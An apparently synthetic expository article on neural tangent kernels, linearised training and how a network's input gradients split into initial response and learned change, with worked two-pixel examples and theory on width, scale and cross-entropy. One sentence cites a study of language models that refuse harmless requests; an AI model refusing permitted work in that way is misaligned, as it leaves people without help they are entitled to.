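# Explaining a trained network's response to input directions through tangent kernels and linearised training

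## Input directions, gradients and the tangent kernel

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for the presence of a cat. Its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers, determine which function it computes. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. After training, some changes to the input alter the output a lot, and others hardly affect it. For instance, adding a faint texture across a photograph may shift the score substantially, while brightening the whole image barely changes it.

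A trained network's pattern of responses to input directions comes from its architecture, random starting weights and training. The tangent kernel helps trace this pattern to particular training examples. It takes two inputs and measures how much a small training step on one changes the output at the other. Researchers either treat the kernel as fixed throughout training, which amounts to a first-order expansion of the network around its initial weights, or recompute it as the weights change and add up the contributions of the training examples. Both methods need only a few derivatives and a rule for what a single training step does.

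A network with weights θ has output f(x;θ) at input x, which we assume is a single number. The initial weights are θ_0, the final weights θ_T, and the training set consists of pairs (x_i, y_i) of an input and its desired output.

### The response to an input direction

Take an image of two pixels with brightnesses p and q, so that x = (p, q), and a network with one hidden unit:

f(x;θ) = a · max(0, w₁p + w₂q)

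The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the weights θ = (a, w₁, w₂) are (1, 2, 0.1), the output at the image x = (1, 1) is 2.1.

The input gradient, ∇_x f(x;θ), lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each pixel at that image. In this two-pixel example, it is (2, 0.1). An input direction v specifies how much each pixel changes relative to the others. The response to v is the dot product v · ∇_x f(x;θ), which is the rate at which the output rises as x moves along v. Brightening only the first pixel, v = (1, 0), gives a response of 2, while brightening only the second gives 0.1. The direction (1, −20) gives zero because the two effects cancel. Comparing directions only makes sense for vectors of equal length, since doubling v doubles the response. In an image with many pixels, every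 direction at right angles to the gradient has zero response, so a network can have a large input gradient and still be locally flat along all but one of a set of perpendicular axes.

For a linear model, the input gradient is the vector of coefficients, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat it as the natural counterpart of those coefficients for a deep network. They also show how it can mislead, using the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, even though moving x back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. This flattening, or saturation, also occurs in large image classifiers. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) illustrates it with Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet, by tracking the score of one class as a grey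 image gradually turns into a real one.

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the input gradient is constant inside each. A prediction from the gradient is therefore exact up to the edge of the region but can be badly wrong beyond it. In the two-pixel network, darkening the first pixel by 1 lowers the output by 2, as the gradient predicts. For a darkening of 3, the gradient predicts an output of −3.9, but the hidden unit switches off and the output falls only to 0.

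The response at a single input describes only the effect of small changes around that input, so a zero response does not establish that the network ignores a pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues address this by integrating the gradient along the straight line between two inputs. The accumulated responses add up to the full difference in output, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change, often too faint for a person to notice, chosen to alter the network's decision. The simplest method moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss's derivative with respect to that pixel. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) apply this method to tangent kernels.

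### What one training step does to the output

Training needs a loss ℓ, which grows as the output on an example moves away from the desired output y_i. The squared loss is ℓ = ½(f(x_i;θ) − y_i)². We write r_i for the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output. For the squared loss, r_i = f(x_i;θ) − y_i, which is negative when the output is too low and zero when the network fits the example.

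The parameter gradient, ∇_θ f(x;θ), is the list of derivatives of the output at x with respect to the weights. It has one entry per weight, where the input gradient has one entry per pixel. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is r_i times the parameter gradient, so a step on example i gives new weights

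θ′ = θ − η r_i ∇_θ f(x_i;θ)

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. The effect of this step on the output at any other input x follows from a first-order Taylor expansion in the weights:

f(x;θ′) = f(x;θ) + ∇_θ f(x;θ) · (θ′ − θ) + O(‖θ′ − θ‖²)

Substituting the step into the middle term leaves a dot product of two parameter gradients. That dot product is the tangent kernel,

K_θ(x, x_i) = ∇_θ f(x;θ) · ∇_θ f(x_i;θ)

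and the one-step rule is

f(x;θ′) − f(x;θ) = −η r_i K_θ(x, x_i) + O(η²)

If a step uses several examples and the loss sums their individual losses, their contributions add. If the loss is instead an average over n examples, η is replaced by η/n. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*.

We can check this by hand on the two-pixel network. Suppose the training example is x_i = (0, 1), an image with only the second pixel lit, and the desired output is 1. The network outputs 0.1, so r_i = −0.9. With the weights in the order (a, w₁, w₂), the parameter gradient is (0.1, 0, 1) at x_i and (2.1, 1, 1) at x = (1, 1). Their dot product is 0.21 + 0 + 1 = 1.21. With η = 0.1, the rule predicts that the output at x will rise by 0.09 × 1.21 = 0.1089. After the step, the weights are (1.009, 2, 0.19) and the output is about 2.2097, a rise of 0.1097. The difference of 0.0008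 is the second-order term.

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, derive the same result by asking how far the output at a second input moves when the weights are adjusted just enough to move the output at a first input by a small amount. The second output moves by that amount times the kernel between the two inputs, divided by the kernel of the first input with itself. Influence in this sense is not symmetric, even though the kernel is. In the example, raising the output at x_i by 0.01 raises the output at x by about 0.012, while raising the output at x by 0.01 moves the output at x_i by only 0.0019.

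Charpiat and colleagues propose the kernel, suitably normalised, as a measure of how similar two inputs are for a given network. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses small regression problems, a sine curve and a square wave, to show that this measure can differ from ordinary distance, because nearby inputs need not have similar parameter gradients. An explanation of the form "the network answers this way because it trained on similar examples" therefore depends on similarity as the kernel measures it for that network, which can change as the weights change.

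Researchers routinely use the rule well beyond toy networks. Ren's (2025) thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, centres on how training on one "updating" example changes the network's output on one "observing" example. For a classifier with many outputs, he splits the change in log-probability into three factors: one for converting scores into probabilities, one for the kernel (now a matrix) and one for the loss derivative. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this form to language models that refuse harmless requests. Its kernel has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and the paper analyses only the first token of the reply to keep the analysis manageable.

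### What the step does to the input gradient

The one-step rule holds at every x, so one can differentiate both sides with respect to x while holding the training example still:

∇_x f(x;θ′) − ∇_x f(x;θ) = −η r_i ∇_x K_θ(x, x_i) + O(η²)

Training changes the response to a direction v through the slope of the kernel along v. A step on x_i changes the response at x a lot if the kernel between x and x_i rises steeply as x moves along v, but has no first-order effect on it if the kernel is flat along v, however large the kernel is. For example, an adjustable constant added to the output contributes 1 to the kernel for every pair of inputs. Each training step that changes this constant shifts the output equally at every input, so the constant contributes nothing to the response to any direction.

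For the two-pixel network, when the hidden unit is active at both x and x_i, the kernel is (w · x)(w · x_i) + a²(x · x_i), where w = (w₁, w₂). Its derivative with respect to x is (w · x_i)w + a²x_i, which equals (0.2, 1.01). The rule predicts a change of (0.018, 0.0909) in the input gradient, and the actual gradient after the step is (2.018, 0.1917). Training on an image with only the second pixel lit nearly doubled the response to that pixel. It also slightly increased the response to the first pixel, because both pixels share the output weight a.

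In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps at the boundaries between linear regions, and a finite training step can move a boundary across x. The differentiated rule is reliable only at inputs where this does not happen. Networks with smooth hidden units do not have this problem.

### Initial response and learned change

Over a whole training run the final input gradient splits into two parts:

∇_x f(x;θ_T) = ∇_x f(x;θ_0) + [∇_x f(x;θ_T) − ∇_x f(x;θ_0)]

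The term before the bracket is the initial response, which is the network's input gradient before training. The bracket is the learned change. The same split applies to the output, and it involves no approximation.

The part of a response that was there before training is easy to forget, though. Suppose training of the two-pixel network stopped after its single step. Its strongest response would be to the first pixel, at 2.018, but the initial network already had a response of 2, so no training example is responsible for most of it. Training accounts for about half of the response to the second pixel, 0.0917 out of 0.1917.

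In realistic networks, the initial response is random. Jacot and colleagues use the result that a very wide network with random weights computes a function drawn from a Gaussian process, so two runs with different random seeds start with different input gradients. For this reason, Tsilivis and Kempe often subtract the initial output from the trained network's output before comparing the result with a kernel prediction. The result still depends on the starting weights, because the kernel depends on them too. In the example, the 0.018 that the first pixel gained is proportional to w₁, which training had not yet changed.

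### Freezing the kernel or following it

The one-step rule covers a single step from known weights. Explaining the change learned over thousands of steps also requires accounting for how the kernel changes with the weights. In the two-pixel network it changes quickly, and its value between x and x_i goes from 1.21 to 1.43 in one step.

One strategy is to freeze the kernel at its initial value. This is the same as replacing the network by its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights,

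f_lin(x;θ) = f(x;θ_0) + ∇_θ f(x;θ_0) · (θ − θ_0)

which is the linearised network. It is linear in the weights but generally still a curved function of the input. For the squared loss its training has a closed-form solution, so one can calculate the learned change without training anything. The justification comes from Jacot and colleagues, who proved that in a fully connected network with smooth hidden units and suitably scaled weights, the kernel settles to a fixed, non-random limit as the layers grow infinitely wide and stays constant during training. Roughly, when very many weights share the work, each needs to move only slightly, and the parameter gradients hardly change. Training in which the kernel stays almost constant goes by the name of the lazy regime. A network with a single hidden unit is about as far from that limit as one can get, and how near a practical network comes is a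 matter for measurement.

The other strategy is to follow the kernel along the path that the weights took, applying the one-step rule at each step and adding up the results. This path sum assumes that the steps are small, but not that the kernel stays constant. It requires a record of the weights during training. Training also shapes the kernels in the sum, so a list of contributions from examples does not by itself explain why two inputs came to have similar parameter gradients, a question that does not arise with the frozen kernel.

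### Two meanings of "feature"

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) calls the parameter gradient at an input the input's "tangent feature vector". Theorists accordingly speak of feature learning when the tangent kernel changes substantially during training. The word "feature" on its own is easier to misread, because two research communities use it for different things.

In work on kernels, a feature is a function of the input. Tsilivis and Kempe allow any real-valued function, and derive the ones they study from the kernel. Each comes from an eigenvector u of the kernel matrix, the square table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples. The eigenvector has one entry per example, and multiplying it by the matrix only rescales it, by a factor λ. When λ > 0, the function φ(x) = (1/λ) Σ_j u_j K(x, x_j) equals u_i at each training example x_i and extends these values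 to every other input. This function is called a kernel eigenfunction. It has an input gradient at each x, but it is not itself an input direction.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. In this field, a feature is a property that a person can recognise, such as a grammatical construction, and that something inside the network detects. Even in this field, people use the word loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) objects that it refers sometimes to a component of the model and sometimes to a property of the input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in the space of internal activations and nodes of circuits among the things called features. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives a working definition of a feature as a geometric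 structure in the activations that predicts a concept's presence and is causally relevant to it. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues argue in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) that the field still lacks a theory that formally defines features and predicts when they emerge.

A tangent kernel has eigenfunctions for any data set and any weights, including random ones, and their construction does not refer to anything a person would recognise, so the mathematics does not guarantee that they match interpretable features. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, proposes that the leading eigenvectors of a trained network's kernel may track such features, but describes this as an empirical conjecture outside the theory of the lazy regime. Testing it requires comparing the eigenvectors with a list of interpretable features from another source.

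## Linearising a network around its initial weights

If the tangent kernel stays at its initial value, we can compute the input gradient after training from a formula, without training the network. We derive the formula from the linearised network f_lin. The parameter gradient of f_lin at x is ∇_θ f(x;θ_0), whatever the current weights are, so its tangent kernel cannot change during training. We write this kernel as K_0(x, x′).

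### The output and its input gradient in closed form

Take the squared loss, summed over n training examples, and let the learning rate shrink towards zero while the number of steps grows to match. Training becomes a continuous motion of the weights, known as gradient flow. Time t on this path is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For the linearised network the one-step rule turns into a differential equation with no second-order term left over:

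d f_lin(x;θ_t)/dt = −Σ_i r_i(t) K_0(x, x_i)

This holds at every input, including the training inputs themselves. There the desired outputs are constants, so the left side is also the rate of change of r_j. Collecting the r_j in a vector r, and the kernel values K_0(x_i, x_j) in an n-by-n matrix K, gives

dr/dt = −K r, with solution r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0)

The matrix exponential shrinks the part of r that lies along an eigenvector of K by a factor e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. Integrating the equation for the output then gives

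f_lin(x;θ_t) = f(x;θ_0) + Σ_i c_i(t) K_0(x, x_i)

c(t) = −∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds = K⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))(y − f_0)

where y holds the desired outputs and f_0 the initial outputs at the training inputs. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derive this solution for networks with several outputs. The coefficients c_i do not depend on x, so differentiating with respect to x only touches the initial output and the kernel:

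∇_x f_lin(x;θ_t) = ∇_x f(x;θ_0) + Σ_i c_i(t) ∇_x K_0(x, x_i)

In the linearised account, a network's response at x to an input direction is its initial response plus a weighted sum, over training examples, of the kernel's slope at x in that direction. Tsilivis and Kempe use this formula without the initial response to compute adversarial perturbations. Their version describes the average over random initialisations of an infinitely wide network, where the initial response averages to zero, but the term is needed for any particular network.

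Because the coefficients are integrals over training time, example i receives a large coefficient if the network's output on it stayed wrong in the same direction for a long time. To account for early stopping, one evaluates the coefficients at the time training stopped. If training runs to convergence, the exponential vanishes and c = K⁻¹(y − f_0).

A large coefficient does not by itself mean that a training example was important. Suppose two examples each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other, and the network initially outputs zero on both. If both targets are 1, each coefficient ends at 1/1.9, or about 0.53, because fitting either example also raises the output on the other. If the targets are 1 and −1, the coefficients end at 10 and −10. The response at a nearby input is then ten times the difference between two kernel slopes, so it can be steep even where both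 slopes are modest. If training stopped at t = 1, the coefficients would be 0.45 each when the targets agree, which is most of their final value, but only 0.95 and −0.95 when the targets are opposed.

### A network that the linearisation gets wrong

The formula is exact for the linearised network. Whether it describes the original network is another matter, and a very small example already shows how it can fail. Take the two-pixel image x = (p, q) again, but remove the ReLU:

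f(x;θ) = v(w · x)

Here v is a single output weight, not an input direction. The weights start at v = 1 and w = (0, 1), so the initial output is q and the initial input gradient is (0, 1). The only training example is the image (1, 0) with target 1.

With the weights in the order (v, w₁, w₂), the initial parameter gradient is (q, p, q) at x and (0, 1, 0) at the training image. Their dot product is K_0(x, x_1) = p. The kernel of the training image with itself is 1, and the initial error is −1, so c(t) = 1 − e^(−t). The linearised network therefore computes q + (1 − e^(−t))p at time t, and its input gradient approaches (1, 1). Training adds a response to p and leaves the response to q unchanged, which seems reasonable because q was zero in the only training image.

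Exact gradient flow on the original network gives a different answer. Writing r = vw₁ − 1 for the error, the weights move according to

dv/dt = −r w₁, dw₁/dt = −r v, dw₂/dt = 0

Under these equations, v² and |w|² change at the same rate, −2rvw₁, so their difference stays at its initial value of 0. Since w₂ stays at 1, v² = w₁² + 1 throughout. Training stops when vw₁ = 1, so w₁ ≈ 0.786 and v ≈ 1.272. The final input gradient is vw = (1, 1.272).

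Both networks fit the training image perfectly, but at the image (0, 1) the linearised network outputs 1 and the original outputs 1.272. Training left w₂ unchanged but raised v, which multiplies the hidden unit's output, and so amplified the original network's response to a pixel that was dark in all of the training data. The linearised network does not include this effect because its kernel is fixed at the start of training, when the kernel's slope along q, w₁w₂, is 0. In the original network, the kernel changes during training, and this slope reaches 0.786 by the end.

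### Scale

Why does the kernel move so much here? Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compare two rates of change in the first training step: how fast the loss falls, and how fast the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights changes. The linearisation is good if the loss falls substantially before the derivative has changed much. Let h(θ) be the vector of outputs at the training inputs, Dh its first derivative with respect to the weights and D²h its second. For the squared loss the comparison comes down to one number,

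κ = ‖h(θ_0) − y‖ · ‖D²h(θ_0)‖ / ‖Dh(θ_0)‖²

Training is in the lazy regime when κ is far below 1, though it can also be lazy when κ is large. In the example, all three norms equal 1, so κ = 1.

The simplest way to lower κ is to multiply the network's output by a large constant α. The first and second derivatives both grow by a factor of α, but κ divides by the square of the first, so it falls as 1/α provided that the initial error does not grow too. In the example, the initial error stays the same because the initial output on the training image is zero. With α = 10, training ends when 10vw₁ = 1, which gives v ≈ 1.005 and an input gradient of (1, 10.049). The linearised network gives (1, 10). The difference in the second component is 0.049, compared with 0.272 without the scaling, and is about 1/(2α) for large α.

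Scaling also raises the initial response to q to 10. The linearised prediction of (1, 10) is close in relative terms mostly because this initial response dominates both the prediction and the trained network's response. It can be removed by subtracting the initial output from the network before training, as Chizat and colleagues do in their experiments with image classifiers, or by duplicating every hidden unit and giving the two copies opposite output weights. Both methods make the initial output, and therefore the initial input gradient, zero at every input. Subtraction gives a fairer test, in which the example ends at (1, 0.049) against a linearised prediction of (1, 0).

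For a general smooth model whose initial output is zero on the training set, Chizat and colleagues prove that the outputs of the original and linearised networks differ by at most order 1/α up to any fixed time. The loss need not be convex, but the constant in this bound can grow exponentially with the training time. For the squared loss, they show that it grows at most with the square of the time. Their result for training of any length requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, and enough weights that small changes to them can shift the training outputs in any combination.

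In the same paper, standard image classifiers lost accuracy when made lazy in this way. So although scaling can make the linear approximation accurate, this is not evidence that it is accurate in ordinary training.

### Width

Widening a network works through the same mechanism. Suppose we replace the single hidden unit in the example with m identical copies and multiply their sum by 1/√m. The output is then √m · v(w · x), and under gradient flow each copy's weights follow exactly the path they would follow with α = √m, so a hundred copies behave like α = 10. If we multiply the sum by 1/m instead, the output is v(w · x) again, training only slows down, and the linearised network is still off by 0.272 at any width.

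Real networks start with random units. For a network with one hidden layer of m units, whose initial weights are random and independent and whose outputs average zero, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected κ by a constant times 1/√m + 1/(m·a), where a is the factor multiplying the sum of the units' outputs. The bound goes to zero as m grows if a = 1/√m, but not if a = 1/m. In the second case, the network approaches the mean-field limit, where the hidden units still move substantially during training.

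The constant-kernel theorem of Jacot and colleagues uses a factor of 1/√m in each layer. It describes the infinite-width limit and gives no rate of convergence. Lee and colleagues prove a rate for gradient descent with the squared loss. If the kernel matrix of the infinitely wide network has no zero eigenvalue and the learning rate is small enough, the outputs of the original and linearised networks differ by order 1/√m throughout training at each input of length at most 1. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues does not cover ReLU networks, but *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide, fully trained ReLU network matches the kernel formula at any given input.

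The constants hidden in such statements can be enormous. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a proof that a computer can check line by line and that states every condition explicitly. It covers networks with one hidden layer and smooth, bounded hidden units such as tanh. For 16 training points in 8 dimensions, the proof requires around 2 × 10⁸ hidden units to get the initial kernel close enough to its average, and between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ to keep it there during training. For 32 points in 16 dimensions, the requirement rises to at least 10¹⁶. These widths are sufficient but not necessary, and they guarantee only that the error on the training points decays exponentially.

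Measurements are much more encouraging. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 images of horses and planes, and the linearised network closely tracked its outputs, individual weights and loss. A wide residual network, a convolutional design common in computer vision, also stayed close to its linearisation on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The error shrank with width and grew with the size of the training set, so a network wide enough for a few hundred images may be too narrow for many thousands.

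In small experiments on handwritten digits, the kernel changed by roughly 1/m during training, whereas a randomly initialised network's kernel differs from its infinite-width limit by about 1/√m. The kernel computed from a network's actual initial weights therefore predicts that network better than the infinite-width kernel does, as Lee and colleagues confirmed. Explaining one trained network's responses requires its initial weights anyway, to compute the initial response.

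### Small steps

Gradient flow idealises training with small steps. This idealisation is easy to drop for the linearised network, because each step of size η multiplies the error vector by I − ηK. After s steps, (I − ηK)^s replaces e^(−Kt) in the coefficients. This converges only if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K. The theorem of Lee and colleagues requires a slightly stricter bound, with η below 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel matrix.

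In the original network, the step size can change where training ends up, even when it converges. With a learning rate of 1, the first step moves w₁ from 0 to 1 but leaves v at 1, because v has no gradient while w₁ = 0. The error is then zero, so training stops, and the final input gradient is (1, 1), exactly as the linearised network predicts. With a learning rate of 0.5, v grows a little during training and the input gradient ends near (1, 1.19). The value 1.272 is specific to gradient flow. The agreement with the linearisation at a learning rate of 1 is a coincidence of this example, which shows why the approximation should not be judged by a single run.

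### Cross-entropy

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and softmax converts the logits to probabilities. A finite logit never yields a probability of exactly 1, so if a network can classify its training set perfectly, training keeps lowering the loss by pushing the logits towards infinity. This moves the weights ever further from their initial values, so no fixed width keeps the kernel constant indefinitely. Lee and colleagues observed this effect in practice when linearised and original networks diverged late in training.

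Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, identify two changes that restore the lazy regime. One is to add a penalty ½β‖θ − θ_0‖² to the loss, which holds the weights near their starting point. The other is to train on targets that give every class some probability, for instance 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, a common practice called label smoothing. In both cases the best logits are finite. Plenk and colleagues prove that with smooth hidden units, the gap between the original and linearised logits is then at most of order 1/√m, up to a power of log m, for all inputs in a bounded region and all training times. (With label smoothing, this applies after removing any constant added to all the logits, which has no effect on the probabilities.)

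For the penalised loss, the coefficients take a remarkably simple form. Training ends where the gradient of the loss and that of the penalty cancel, so the linearised network satisfies θ − θ_0 = −(1/β) Σ_i r_i ∇_θ f(x_i;θ_0), with r_i evaluated at the end of training. The input gradient follows:

∇_x f_lin(x) = ∇_x f(x;θ_0) − (1/β) Σ_i r_i ∇_x K_0(x, x_i)

With two classes and a single logit, r_i is the predicted probability minus the target. Take β = 0.01 and a training image with target 1. If the trained network gives it a probability of 0.99, its coefficient is 1, and if the probability is only 0.6, the coefficient is 40. Examples whose predictions are still uncertain therefore dominate the sum. Under the squared loss without a penalty, in contrast, every final error is zero, and the coefficients reflect only errors from earlier in training. The drawback of using the final r_i is that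 finding them requires solving a system of nonlinear equations numerically.

With label smoothing and no penalty, the linearised network reaches the target probabilities exactly. It therefore reaches the same solution as it would under the squared loss with each target probability replaced by its logit. For example, 0.9 becomes log 9, about 2.2.

To test this at ordinary network sizes, Plenk and colleagues trained a four-layer network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and tracked the kernel's value for each of three inputs paired with itself. With hard targets, the kernel diverged. With label smoothing, it settled noticeably away from its initial value, because the required width rises as the loss becomes flatter. With a penalty of β = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even at fairly low width. These results suggest that the penalty is the safer way to make the formula applicable, since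 with label smoothing the formula may be inaccurate for networks of practical width.

This linearisation applies to the network's logits. A network whose output includes the softmax does not have a constant tangent kernel in the wide limit, so the softmax has to be treated as part of the loss. For two classes, the response of the predicted probability P is P(1 − P) times the response of the logit, so it can be small even where the logit is steep if P is close to 0 or 1.

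### From outputs to input gradients

The theorems on width and scale bound differences in output, and Lee and colleagues compare outputs, weights and losses. Explaining responses to input directions requires the input gradients to agree, which these results do not guarantee. For example, if the original and linearised networks took a single number x as input and their outputs differed by δ·sin(x/δ²), the outputs would agree to within δ everywhere, but the slopes would differ by up to 1/δ. With δ = 0.01, the slopes could differ by 100.

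Ruling this out takes some control over how sharply the difference bends. Let g be the difference between the two outputs along a line through x, and suppose that |g| ≤ δ and that its second derivative is at most M in size. Moving a distance s either way from x, Taylor's theorem gives |g′(x)| ≤ δ/s + Ms/2. The best choice of s yields

|g′(x)| ≤ √(2δM)

With M = 1, an output error of 0.01 allows a slope error of about 0.14. The sine function can exceed this limit only because its second derivative reaches 1/δ³. The output bound of Plenk and colleagues holds uniformly over inputs, as this argument requires, and their conditions also cover the squared loss. So if the second derivatives of both networks stay bounded as the width m grows, the slope error shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/4), up to logarithms. This guaranteed rate is slower than the one for the outputs. The argument fails for ReLU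 networks because their slope jumps, so no such M exists.

One can also apply the linearisation argument to the input gradient itself. Let θ be the final weights of the original network and θ̄ those of the linearised one. The difference between their input gradients splits into

[∇_x f(x;θ) − ∇_x f_lin(x;θ)] + [∇_x f_lin(x;θ) − ∇_x f_lin(x;θ̄)]

The first bracket is the remainder of a Taylor expansion of ∇_x f in the weights. It is at most proportional to ‖θ − θ_0‖² if the mixed derivative of f, once in the input and once in the weights, changes smoothly with the weights. The second bracket is at most proportional to ‖θ − θ̄‖. Chizat and colleagues use the same split for outputs away from the training set, and their bounds on the weights also apply here. When the initial output on the training set is zero and the conditions for training of any length hold, ‖θ − θ_0‖ is of order 1/α and ‖θ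 − θ̄‖ is of order (log α)/α². After multiplying by the output scale α, the error in the input gradient is at most of order (log α)/α. The gap of about 1/(2α) in the worked example is within this bound.

For width, the corresponding question is whether the mixed derivatives shrink fast enough. In a network with one hidden layer, a single input number x and smooth hidden units φ, Plenk and colleagues point out that the second derivative with respect to the hidden weight w_j is a_j φ″(w_j x)x²/√m, where a_j is the output weight. Differentiating once more in x gives

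a_j [2x φ″(w_j x) + w_j x² φ‴(w_j x)]/√m

For Gaussian initial weights and bounded derivatives of φ, the largest of these entries is of order (log m)/√m, so it vanishes almost as quickly as before. The derivatives that involve the output weights behave similarly. In this case the frozen kernel should therefore predict slopes nearly as well as outputs, provided the two sets of final weights are also close. The calculation is longer for deep networks, and a bound on outputs does not replace it.

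Another way to control the input gradient is to train on it. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) studies a loss that includes both the desired output at each training point and the desired slope along chosen directions. It proves that a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer fits both. The required width grows with the sixth power of the number of examples and the fourth power of the number of directions. The result does not show which slopes a network acquires in ordinary training, where the loss does not specify them.

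Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, directly bound the size of the input gradient for ReLU networks. They consider one hidden layer of m units, with output weights fixed at ±1 and inputs of length 1 in d dimensions, and assume that each unit's incoming weights have moved by at most a constant over √m. For a given input, with high probability, every such network has an output of constant order but an input gradient whose length is of order √d, so one step of length about 1/√d along the gradient is enough to flip the decision. The theorem requires m to be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width meets both conditions until d reaches about three million, so for images of ordinary size the evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments on trained networks, in which perturbations of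 this size flipped the decision.

This result indicates where the large gradient comes from, although it doesn't compare the network with its linearisation. Each of the m units contributes to the input gradient with a factor of 1/√m and has moved by at most C/√m, where C is the constant in their assumption. As long as the same units stay active, these movements together change the gradient by at most C, while its initial length is of order √d. So in high dimensions, most of the trained network's input gradient can come from the initial response. The sum over training examples may then account for the learned change very accurately but explain only a small part of the measured sensitivity. Initialising the hidden units in pairs whose outputs cancel removes the initial response, but also removes the randomness that the theorem of Wang and colleagues relies on.

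## Which variations a fixed kernel learns first

The closed-form solution adds up one term per training example. If we regroup the sum by the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix K, it gives the order in which training fits different patterns in the data. Let u_k be the eigenvectors, each scaled to length 1, and λ_k their eigenvalues. Let b_k = u_k · (y − f_0), which measures how much of the gap between the desired and the initial outputs lies along u_k. The coefficients become

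c(t) = Σ_k b_k u_k (1 − e^(−λ_k t))/λ_k

Let φ_k(x) be the kernel eigenfunction built from u_k. The output and the input gradient of the linearised network are then

f_lin(x;θ_t) = f(x;θ_0) + Σ_k (1 − e^(−λ_k t)) b_k φ_k(x)

∇_x f_lin(x;θ_t) = ∇_x f(x;θ_0) + Σ_k (1 − e^(−λ_k t)) b_k ∇_x φ_k(x)

Training never reduces the error along eigenvectors with λ_k = 0. Along any other eigenvector u_k, training halves the error by time 0.69/λ_k, so halving it takes 100 times longer if the eigenvalue is 100 times smaller.

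The learned change in the input gradient is thus a sum of eigenfunction gradients, each with a weight that grows during training. An eigenfunction that training fits early may still contribute little to the response to a direction v at x if the targets barely contain it, so that b_k is small, or if its slope v · ∇_x φ_k(x) is small.

### Two pixels at different speeds

Take the network f(x;θ) = v(w · x) again, with initial weights v = 1 and w = (0, 1). Its initial kernel is

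K_0(x, x′) = pp′ + 2qq′

The second pixel, q, counts twice as much as p because at these weights both v and w₂ affect the response to q, while only w₁ affects the response to p.

Suppose the training set is the four images (±1, ±1), with brightness measured relative to a medium grey. The two pixels are uncorrelated across these images, so one eigenfunction is a multiple of p and another is a multiple of q. Each eigenvalue is the pixel's summed squared brightness times its factor in the kernel, which gives 4 for p and 8 for q, so the linearised network learns the second pixel's contribution at twice the rate of the first's. If the desired output is p + 2q and the initial output is q, training has to add p + q. The learned change in the input gradient at time t is then (1 − e^(−4t), 1 − e^(−8t)), which equals (0.33, 0.55) at t = 0.1.

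If the first pixel takes the values ±2 instead, its variance is four times larger, its eigenvalue rises to 16, and the learned change at t = 0.1 is (0.80, 0.55). The network now learns its response to the first pixel faster than its response to the second, although the network and its initial weights are the same. The learned change ends at (1, 1) in both cases, so the difference matters only if training stops early.

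### Eigenfunctions and input directions

Both eigenfunctions in this example are linear, so each has the same gradient at every input and we can loosely say that the network learns one direction before another. We can't say this of a nonlinear eigenfunction, because its gradient varies between inputs. Suppose the inputs lie on a circle, x = (cos α, sin α), and the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, as it does for a very wide, fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights. With many evenly spaced training inputs, the eigenfunctions are very nearly multiples of cos kα and sin kα for whole numbers k. Moving along the circle changes cos kα at the rate −k sin kα, which is zero at α = 0 and reaches k in size elsewhere. The direction of movement in the input plane also changes from point to point. An eigenfunction like this therefore gives a direction only at a particular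 input, through its gradient there.

Because of the factor k in the slope, outputs and input gradients can also converge at very different times. Suppose the target is cos α + 0.1 cos 10α, the initial output is zero, and the eigenvalues are 1 for the slow wave and 0.01 for the fast one. At t = 5, training has fitted 99% of the slow wave and 5% of the fast one. The output is within about 0.1 of the target everywhere, but the slope is still off by up to 0.96, and closing nearly all of that gap takes until about t = 500. A network whose loss has almost stopped falling may therefore still be far from its final input gradient.

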